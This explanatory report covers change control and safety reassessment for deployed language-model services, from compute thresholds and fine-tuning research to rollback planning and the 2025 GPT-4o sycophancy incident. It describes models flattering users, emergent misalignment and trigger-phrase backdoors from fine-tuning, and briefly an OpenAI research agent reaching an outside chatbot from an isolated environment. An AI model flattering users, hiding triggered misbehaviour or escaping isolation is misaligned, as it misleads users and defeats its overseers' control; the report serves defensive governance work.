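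A fixed threshold can also include too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models could soon pass the EU's 2023 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments make that necessary. As cheap training spreads, a threshold that once covered only the few most capable models ends up including ordinary ones. However, raising it may leave a more efficient model of real concern just below the new threshold.

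Kaplan's statement doesn't count against effective compute in the same way, because effective compute includes algorithmic progress by definition. But effective compute is hard to measure. Developers generally have to infer how much a new method has improved efficiency from how well the resulting models perform, so a trigger based on effective compute is largely an indirect capability test, and testing the capability directly seems simpler.

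The European Commission also applies a compute threshold to companies that modify somebody else's model. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, but they set out the interpretation it will enforce. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For the invented model, a third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 5 trillion tokens.

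The one-third test applies only to changes made by someone other than the original developer. Anything the original developer does to the model after the main training run starts, including fine-tuning and compression, is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's duties continue however little compute the change uses.

A typical fine-tuning run by an outside company is far below the limit. Six thousand examples of 500 tokens each come to 3 million tokens. Training the invented model on them once would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1.7 million times less than the limit in the one-third test. At the speed of the Apertus training run, that would take about one GPU-hour.

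The Commission deliberately set a high limit so that small companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's legal duties. The limit is meant to establish who is responsible, so it would be unfair to judge it by how well it identifies dangerous changes. But a company would be seriously mistaken to assume that it needs no new safety assessment because it isn't a provider, since one GPU-hour of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

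### What small fine-tuning sets can do

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They trained it on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than 20 cents, and its rate of harmful answers on 330 test prompts rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions, raised the rate from about 5% to more than 30%.

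Harmless data is the more worrying case for change control, because nobody would have flagged it. The effect depends strongly on which examples the developer uses. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson selected 100 harmless-looking examples that most resembled harmful ones in their effect on Llama 2 7B Chat. After fine-tuning on these, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests. It complied with less than 20% after fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen examples, so the number of examples would not have distinguished the two sets.

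In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or how to deal with boredom. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

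In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore didn't cause the broad change, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

The fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a light test that checked only refusals would have given a reassuring result. In another experiment, the researchers put the flaws only in training examples that contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. As with the poisoned documents described earlier, ordinary tests would have missed this, but someone reading the training data might have noticed the phrase.

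Later work both strengthened and limited the result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on several thousand examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice instead of code. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, then gave misaligned answers, at rates of up to 40%. More than 99% of the answers were coherent, which counters the objection that fine-tuning had merely broken the models. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause the effect.

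The 20% figure for GPT-4o comes from selected questions. On a larger set that Betley and colleagues had fixed beforehand, the rate was about 6%. An open Qwen programming model with 32 billion parameters reached only about 5% on the selected questions. The effect was much weaker with 500 examples of flawed code instead of 6,000. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour, so the damage may be easy to repair if somebody notices it. Most of these experiments used data that researchers had designed to be bad. A developer that fine-tunes on carefully checked customer-service conversations faces a smaller risk, but not a negligible one, since harmless data weakened refusals in 84 of the 138 versions that Cao and colleagues tested.

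So no fine-tuning set is small enough to go into the record without a test. The invented team could reasonably start any change to the weights at level 3, with a refusal test, a set of open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, and a review of the training data for unusual repeated phrases. If several similar fine-tuning runs pass, the team could move that narrow type of run down to level 2.

### Testing the triggers against each other

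The table compares how four kinds of trigger respond to events from the invented service. "Late" means the trigger fires only at the next scheduled check.

| Event | Compute | Six-month check | Capability test | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of flawed code | Misses | Late | Probably misses | Catches |
| New web-browsing tool | Misses | Late | Catches, if testers use the tool | Catches |
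| New base model, better method, same compute | Misses | Late | Catches | Catches |
| Fifty small prompt edits | Misses | Catches | Catches a large total gain | Misses |
| Stranger publishes a new jailbreak | Misses | Late | Misses | Misses |

Compute is a poor measure for deciding which changes need a new safety assessment, because most of these changes use hardly any of it. It is still useful at the start of a large training run, when there is nothing to test yet and the developer has to decide how much security and safety work to plan.

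Elapsed time is the simplest trigger for a new assessment and the hardest to dispute. It also accounts for progress outside the company, such as better prompting methods that get more out of an old model. But a harmful change could reach millions of people before the next check, so a time limit works best as a backstop that ensures the model is reassessed even if every other trigger has failed.

Capability tests measure something close to the risk, but they can't detect a change in what a model tends to do. When GPT-4o became too agreeable in 2025, it was still just as able to disagree with users. A developer should therefore add some tests of the model's tendencies, such as refusals and honesty.

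Sorting changes by type is the best first step because it can be done before any testing and takes almost no effort. But it depends on people describing each change correctly, and they sometimes don't know what they have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed what they thought was an unneeded workaround and exposed a bug in how Claude chose its words. A light test at level 2 gives some protection against a wrong label, which is a good reason to reserve level 1 for changes that can't affect the model's answers or that stay within rules the team has already tested.

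The jailbreak in the last row needs a different kind of trigger. Someone has to follow incident reports, user complaints and new research, and have the authority to reopen an assessment. OpenAI lists serious incidents among its grounds for updating a report, and the Code adds near misses and incidents with similar models. Including similar models helps a developer learn from a competitor's failure before its own model fails in the same way.

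### Changes approved in advance

Some changes recur so often that deciding on each one separately is wasteful. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again, but with an approved plan it can make the changes described there without a new application. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA finalised guidance on them for devices that use AI.

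The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify each one.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together.

Suppose a program looks for signs of lung cancer in scans from two brands of scanner. The manufacturer could plan to retrain it for a third brand, using at least a stated number of scans that specialists have already diagnosed. Under the plan, it would release the update only if the program still finds a set share of cancers with no more than a set share of false alarms. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. The plan can't cover retraining the program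 to detect heart disease, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

The procedure works partly because the program has one purpose and one kind of input, and specialists can establish the right answer. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and nobody can list all the ways a change might go wrong. In the experiment with flawed code, a developer following a plan that tested only programming would have approved a model that gave dangerous advice about boredom. The FDA also reviews each plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas an AI developer would usually approve its own.

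However, many changes to a language-model service are narrow even though the model isn't. A new release of the inference engine is supposed to leave the answers the same, so any clear difference counts as a failure, and the team doesn't have to predict what kind of difference it will be. The same applies to moving to a new chip or repacking the weight files. For these changes, a plan could look like this:

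```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE. Change approved in advance for EX70B-7.
planned_change: PC-04
covers: newer release of the same inference engine
excludes: [new precision, new chip type, new sampling order]
acceptance:
  - token probabilities within the approved tolerance on 500 prompts
  - 2,000 shared safety prompts; upper bound on worsening under 0.5 points
  - 50 prompts at every batch size from 1 to 256
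  - all tests for known workarounds pass
reference: EX70B-7              # never the previous engine release
if_any_fail: do not deploy; open a level 3 assessment
expires: after 6 uses or 12 months, whichever comes first
```

The exclusions prevent a routine upgrade from including a more serious change, such as a new default precision. The fixed reference stops small losses from accumulating over six upgrades. The expiry date forces someone to check whether the tests are still good enough, since an engine released next year may have features that nobody considered when writing the plan.

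Advance approval suits compression less well, because compression's effects on refusals are harder to predict. A plan could cover 8-bit compression of each new version with the same tool and settings, as long as every compressed file goes through the safety tests. For fine-tuning, a plan might cover monthly training on one kind of customer conversation, with fixed limits on the source of the data and a broad set of tests afterwards. A plan shouldn't cover new tools, new groups of users with fewer restrictions, or reinforcement learning on new kinds of task. These changes are meant to let the model do something it couldn't do before, so the earlier safety evidence doesn't cover the result.

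## Reviewing a change and approving a new baseline

A change that no advance plan covers needs its own review, which ends in a new approved baseline or a recorded refusal. A new system prompt and a new base model go through the same steps, though these might take an afternoon for the prompt and months for the model.

### From request to decision

1. Change request: the requester explains the change and attaches version numbers, test evidence, a risk assessment and a rollback plan, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends.
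2. Affected items: the requester lists every configuration item that will change, and the owners of related items confirm that theirs won't.
3. Impact analysis: the safety team writes down what could get worse and which test would show it.
4. Tests: testers run them on the exact version meant for release.
5. Independent challenge: a reviewer who neither built the change nor chose the tests looks for reasons to refuse it.
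6. Decision: named people approve the change, refuse it or set conditions, and record why.
7. Staged release: the new version gets a small share of traffic, then more.
8. Observation: the team watches it for a fixed period, with the old version ready to return.
9. New manifest and changelog: the team records the new state and how it differs from the old one.
10. Retention: the old baseline stays complete and usable.

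Some affected items are easy to miss. Replacing 16-bit weights with 8-bit ones also requires different routines in the inference engine, and the token probabilities stored for the hourly checks will no longer match the model's output. If nobody lists those probabilities as affected, every server will raise a false alarm on release day.

The Alliance's guidelines call for designated "model stewards" to approve every model change, and for a register with the approvers' names and the times. They also call for sign-off from machine-learning, security and compliance teams before a new model environment goes into production. The people who test for harmful behaviour aren't on that list, so a developer should add them. In its older guide to cloud services, the Cloud Security Alliance asks for an authorised and suitably skilled change control board, and blames many failures on team members who each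 assumed that somebody else was doing the job. The invented team could avoid this by giving each role a definite power:

| Role | Power over a change |
|---|---|
| Requester | Proposes it and supplies evidence, but can't approve it |
| Item owner | Approves level 1 changes to that item |
| Safety lead | May block any change at levels 2 to 4 |
| Independent reviewer | May delay the decision until someone answers each objection |
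| Model owner | Approves levels 2 and 3 if nobody has blocked them |
| Chief executive | Approves level 4; may overrule a block in writing, with a copy to the board |

Whether anyone should be able to overrule the safety lead is debatable. At OpenAI, for example, company leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group. An absolute veto would let one overcautious person hold up a release indefinitely, even a release that fixes a safety problem. But leaders with a launch date are poor judges of an objection that would delay it. Requiring written reasons and telling the board don't remove the pressure to launch, but they make a careless decision riskier for the person who makes it.

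### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one failed review in unusual detail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a second account on May 2.

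The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes to training, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI often tests such changes separately and then combines them in one model. Each of these had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Stored memories about users also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

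The offline tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't yet reached the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests of problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

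OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained with the same kind of rating as a reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in such a trial, so this result was weak evidence that the new reward was harmless.

Expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against good numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Neither account includes figures from the trial, so outsiders can't tell how strong those signals were.

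OpenAI monitored the release for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would:

- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even on qualitative evidence and when user trials look good
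- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

The first of these commitments matters most, but it is hard to apply. Experienced testers probably find something slightly off in many good models, and a team that stopped each time would release very little. A workable rule is to delay the decision long enough to run a targeted test when a tester is uneasy. If two testers dislike a model's tone, the team could write 300 prompts in which users propose bad ideas, and count how often the old and new versions agree. This would take a day or two and give the people making the decision a measured result to weigh against the trial.

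The case also supports testing the combined model even when every part has passed. OpenAI did evaluate the combination, but its tests couldn't detect the problem. A slower release might not have helped much, since the small trial was already a first stage and its results looked good.

### Approval in stages at OpenAI

OpenAI's current procedure is much stricter, at least for its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them.

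| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence required or planned | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no internet access during training | Documented safety argument before training continues (still in development) | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
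| Public release | Many more users, tasks and environments | Broader safety tests and automated attacks; outside testing for the most capable models | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means that the model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI doesn't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it isolates models first. When staff start using a model outside isolation, it can directly affect the company's own systems, and OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk. The weights may be the same before and after, so a procedure that reviewed only changes to the weights would miss this change in risk.

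Some of the tests before staff use replay records of earlier work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model behaves on realistic tasks. Before public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from staff use to look for changes in the model's behaviour. Staff use is a good way to find a model that evades restrictions while programming, but it would probably be less good at finding one that flatters lonely users.

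A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear engineers use safety cases, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes them for training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to reason about than aircraft or reactors. Reviewers should therefore expect a careful written argument at this stage, but one less rigorous than aircraft certification requires.

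OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four outside organisations that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. Being able to publish criticism gives an assessor some influence over a release, but not the power to block it.

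OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behaviour. This is a much wider range of evidence than the company had for GPT-4o in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, so the division of powers may change too.

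Other developers publish less about individual approvals. METR found that their safety policies share commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready, to say when evaluations will take place, and to have internal and external oversight. These commitments mainly address severe risks from new abilities, while the Cloud Security Alliance's procedures cover routine changes. Neither approach seems to have adequately covered the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's personality and posed no obvious new danger. The update passed through a routine process that had no test for what went wrong.

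### A worked decision: moving to 8-bit serving

Suppose the invented service still runs EX70B-6, with 16-bit weights, on 1,000 chips. The serving lead files change request CR-412 to switch to 8-bit weights. The smaller files leave more memory for users' conversations, so 800 chips could handle the same traffic. At $2 per chip-hour, this would save about $3.5 million a year.

The change starts at level 3 because it alters the weights. In the impact analysis, the safety team writes that compression is unlikely to give the model new abilities but could weaken its refusals. The team therefore keeps the earlier hacking results, with a note explaining why, and runs a refusal test of 5,000 dangerous requests with the filters off. This test has stricter limits than the general content-policy test. The upper bound on the drop in the refusal rate since the last version must be below 0.5 percentage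 points, and the observed drop since the original release, EX70B-1, must not exceed 0.5 points.

| Compared with | Failures, old and new | Observed worsening | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX70B-6 | 50 and 62 | 0.24 points (upper bound 0.47) | Upper bound below 0.5 | Pass |
| EX70B-1 | 35 and 62 | 0.54 points | Observed value at most 0.5 | Fail |

EX70B-6 and the 8-bit candidate both fail on the same 32 prompts. Only EX70B-6 fails on another 18, and only the candidate fails on another 30. The upper bound is calculated from those 48 changed verdicts with the formula for shared prompts given earlier.

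The limit exists to catch loss that accumulates across releases, even when the latest change, in this case compression, caused less than half of it. The serving lead can fairly point out that EX70B-6 was already 0.30 points worse than EX70B-1, and that nobody stopped the releases that made it worse. But the original release failed on 35 prompts, and the candidate would fail on 77% more.

It is also tempting to run the test again, because the candidate is only two failures over the limit. With new random seeds, 62 failures could easily become 59. If the team reruns failed tests but never reruns passed ones, however, it will approve models that are slightly too bad. The legitimate choices are less convenient:

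| Choice | Cost | Effect on the accumulated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the change | About $3.5 million a year in extra chips | Stays at 0.30 points |
| Compress more carefully and test again | One or two weeks | Must come down to 60 failures or fewer |
| Restore refusals through more training, then compress | Several weeks and a new assessment of the changed weights | Could recover part of the earlier loss |
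| Lower the filter's cut-off and ask for an exception | More refusals of harmless requests | Bare model still exceeds the limit |
| Grant a 60-day exception | More harmful answers in the meantime | Exceeds the limit openly, with an end date |
| Make EX70B-6 the new reference | Nothing at first | Hides 0.30 points |

If the service receives 100,000 dangerous requests a day, a worsening of 0.24 percentage points means about 240 more harmful answers a day before filtering. That makes it hard to justify an exception for cheaper chips, though one might be reasonable if the alternative were an engine with a serious security flaw. Reviewers should never change the reference or a threshold in the middle of a decision.

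Before choosing, someone should read the candidate's answers to the 30 prompts that only it failed. If several give usable instructions for a weapon, the team should reject the candidate whatever its overall rate. If most are borderline answers that the grader judged harshly, people should check the original release's answers in the same way, because correcting only the candidate's failures would bias the comparison.

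Suppose the team decides to compress more carefully. The second candidate uses one scale for every 64 weights instead of every 128. This usually reduces rounding errors, and it increases the size of the files from about 72 to 74 gigabytes. The candidate fails on 53 prompts, 14 of which EX70B-6 had passed. Its upper bound against EX70B-6 is about 0.22 points, and its loss against EX70B-1 is 0.36 points. Because this is a second attempt, the team also runs all three versions on 5,000 new prompts, and the candidate stays within both limits. The model owner and the safety lead approve it as EX70B-7.

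```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE. Change record, shortened.
change: CR-412
from: EX70B-6
to: EX70B-7
requested_by: serving lead
reason: serve the same traffic on 800 chips instead of 1,000
level: 3
changed: [weights, serving_software, chip_count, monitoring_references]
confirmed_unchanged: [tokenizer, chat_template, system_prompt, safety_filter]
attempts:
  - {group_size: 128, result: failed limit against EX70B-1}
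  - {group_size: 64, result: passed on old and fresh prompts}
accumulated_loss: {against: EX70B-1, points: 0.36, limit: 0.5}
objections: {raised: 3, answered: 2, accepted_as_risk: 1}
approved_by: [model owner, safety lead]
approved_on: 2026-11-20
release_steps: [1%, 10%, 50%, 100%]
observation: 14 days at 100%
rollback_to: EX70B-6
```

The failed attempt stays in the record. Without it, a later reviewer would see one clean pass and have no reason to ask how many versions the team had tried. The record also shows the accumulated loss to the next requester, who has only 0.14 points left and may want to improve the refusals before proposing anything else.

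### Release and observation

A small first stage protects most users from a gross fault, but it is unlikely to reveal a small rise in harmful answers. At 1% of traffic, the new version would receive about 1,000 dangerous requests a day. If its failure rate were 1.24% instead of 1%, the team would expect about 12 failures instead of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The team would need about 11,500 dangerous requests for an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. Collecting them would take more than 11 days at 1% of traffic, but little more than one day at 10%. The team should therefore base the stages on how many relevant requests the new version has handled, as well as on the number of days.

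The team should set the conditions for stopping in advance, as with test thresholds. These conditions should include complaints and staff impressions, because ratings alone can mislead, as they did with GPT-4o.

Servers check what they load against a manifest, so the manifest for EX70B-7 must exist before the first server switches. During the release, both baselines are valid, each for its own group of servers. When the observation period ends, the team marks EX70B-7 as the only current baseline and publishes the changelog entry. Customers need a shorter version of the entry that gives the new precision, any known change in behaviour and the date. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later considered that a mistake.

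### Emergency changes

Some faults need fixing before all ten steps can be completed. In its guidance on control CCC-08, the Cloud Security Alliance allows a fast track when the service or its security is under imminent threat, followed by retrospective approval within a deadline the organisation sets. Each exception needs a named requester, a reason, a defined scope and an expiry date.

The invented team could let the engineer on duty make any change that reduces what the service can do, including stopping it, removing a tool, lowering the filter's cut-off and returning to the last approved baseline. A change that lets the service do more, such as turning off a filter that blocks too many harmless messages, would need the safety lead's agreement even at night. The team would review every emergency change within two working days, and each would expire after seven days unless somebody approved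 it through the normal procedure.

OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's prompt was an emergency change that reduced the harm within hours while engineers prepared the full rollback. But a prompt written in an evening is an untested change to a safety-relevant item, and teams tend to leave such patches in place after the crisis. An expiry date forces them to test the patch or remove it.

Getting the authority to stop a job can be a bigger problem than having the technology to do it. On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's research agents found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be isolated. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research job's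 output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed helps only if someone on duty may give the order without first finding a manager.

Reviewers should also count how many changes are labelled emergencies. If a team that makes 1,000 changes a year calls 200 of them emergencies, its normal procedure is probably so slow that engineers use the emergency label to avoid it.

### What rollback requires

To make rollback possible, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends capturing a rollback point with every model change, including the model's files, its performance before and after, and its environment. For a chat service, stored user data needs attention as well:

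| Item | What can go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and template | The old weights receive tokens they weren't trained on | Restore them with the weights in one step |
| System prompt | Instructions written for the new model confuse the old one | Restore the prompt that testers used with the old version |
| Filters | Old cut-offs let through an attack discovered since | Keep newer protections after testing them with the old model |
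| Inference software | An old security flaw returns | Apply the fix to the old baseline and test it again |
| Cached calculations | The old model reads intermediate numbers that the new one computed | Delete the cache |
| Conversations | The old model continues from the new model's bad answers | Test with stored conversations; warn users if needed |
| Memories | False or flattering notes about users survive the rollback | Label each note with the baseline that wrote it |

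Conversations and memories are the hardest part of a rollback. Suppose a sycophantic version tells a user that a reckless business plan is brilliant, then saves a note that the user is a gifted investor. After the rollback, the old model will read both the conversation and the note and may give worse advice than it did in its safety tests. The team can use the label to find every note that the bad version wrote, then delete the notes or ask users to confirm them. A rollback cannot undo actions outside the service, such as emails the model has already sent.

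Rolling back also requires enough chips. EX70B-6 needs 1,000 and EX70B-7 needs 800. If the operator gives up the extra 200 on release day to save money, it can no longer return all users to the old version. Keeping them for the 14 days of full observation costs about $134,000, which is worth spending to avoid turning away a fifth of the traffic in an emergency.

The Alliance wants the team to test a restored model against its functional and compliance benchmarks before users get it. A full set of tests could take days, so the team should do most of the testing in advance. It can keep a tested copy of EX70B-6 ready and repeat the tests whenever it changes a filter or fixes a software flaw. In an emergency, a few minutes of fixed prompts should be enough to confirm that the right version has loaded. The Alliance also recommends recovery exercises at least once a quarter and some surprise drills.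 A drill should include real stored conversations or realistic copies, because a rollback that works on an empty account may still fail for people who have used the service for a year.

After the observation period, the team can release the spare chips but should keep EX70B-6 ready to load until a later baseline replaces it as the rollback target. The team then archives it with its change records. If somebody discovers a serious flaw in EX70B-6 after that, the team should mark it as unfit for rollback but not delete it, since investigators may still need it.

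### Reviewing a baseline that nobody has changed

A baseline can become inadequate while every hash still matches. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work. A test set that represented users well in 2024 would have represented them less well in 2025, even if the model hadn't changed.

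The periodic review that CCC-06 requires should therefore go beyond checking that the files are intact. For EX70B-7, the reviewers could take a fresh sample of user prompts, as privacy rules allow, and compare it with the test prompts. They could then rerun the safety tests with current attack methods. Suppose a jailbreak published in the spring gets past the filter in 7% of attempts. The safety justification holds only up to 5%, so the reviewers would have to reopen the assessment even though the service has not changed since the team approved it.

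They should also review the entries that no program can verify. They can check whether the hosted grader still agrees with people on a sample of old answers. They should find out whether anyone still depends on an exception that should have expired, and whether the named owners still work there.

OpenAI similarly reviews its governance framework, if not each model's baseline, at least once every 12 months, taking into account changes in the law, model abilities, safeguards, industry incidents and good practice. If it finds that it hasn't followed the EU's code, it draws up a plan to correct this. A yearly review seems reasonable for a document of principles. For a public service, a short review every three months and a full one every year would be safer, and the next review should happen sooner if there is a serious incident.

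The team can end the review by confirming, amending or withdrawing the baseline. Confirmation should come with new evidence and a new date, because a signature alone doesn't show that anyone rechecked the baseline. The team should also give some of the review work to people who didn't approve the original baseline. A safety lead who accepted a gap, for example, may well remember the reasons for accepting it better than the gap itself.
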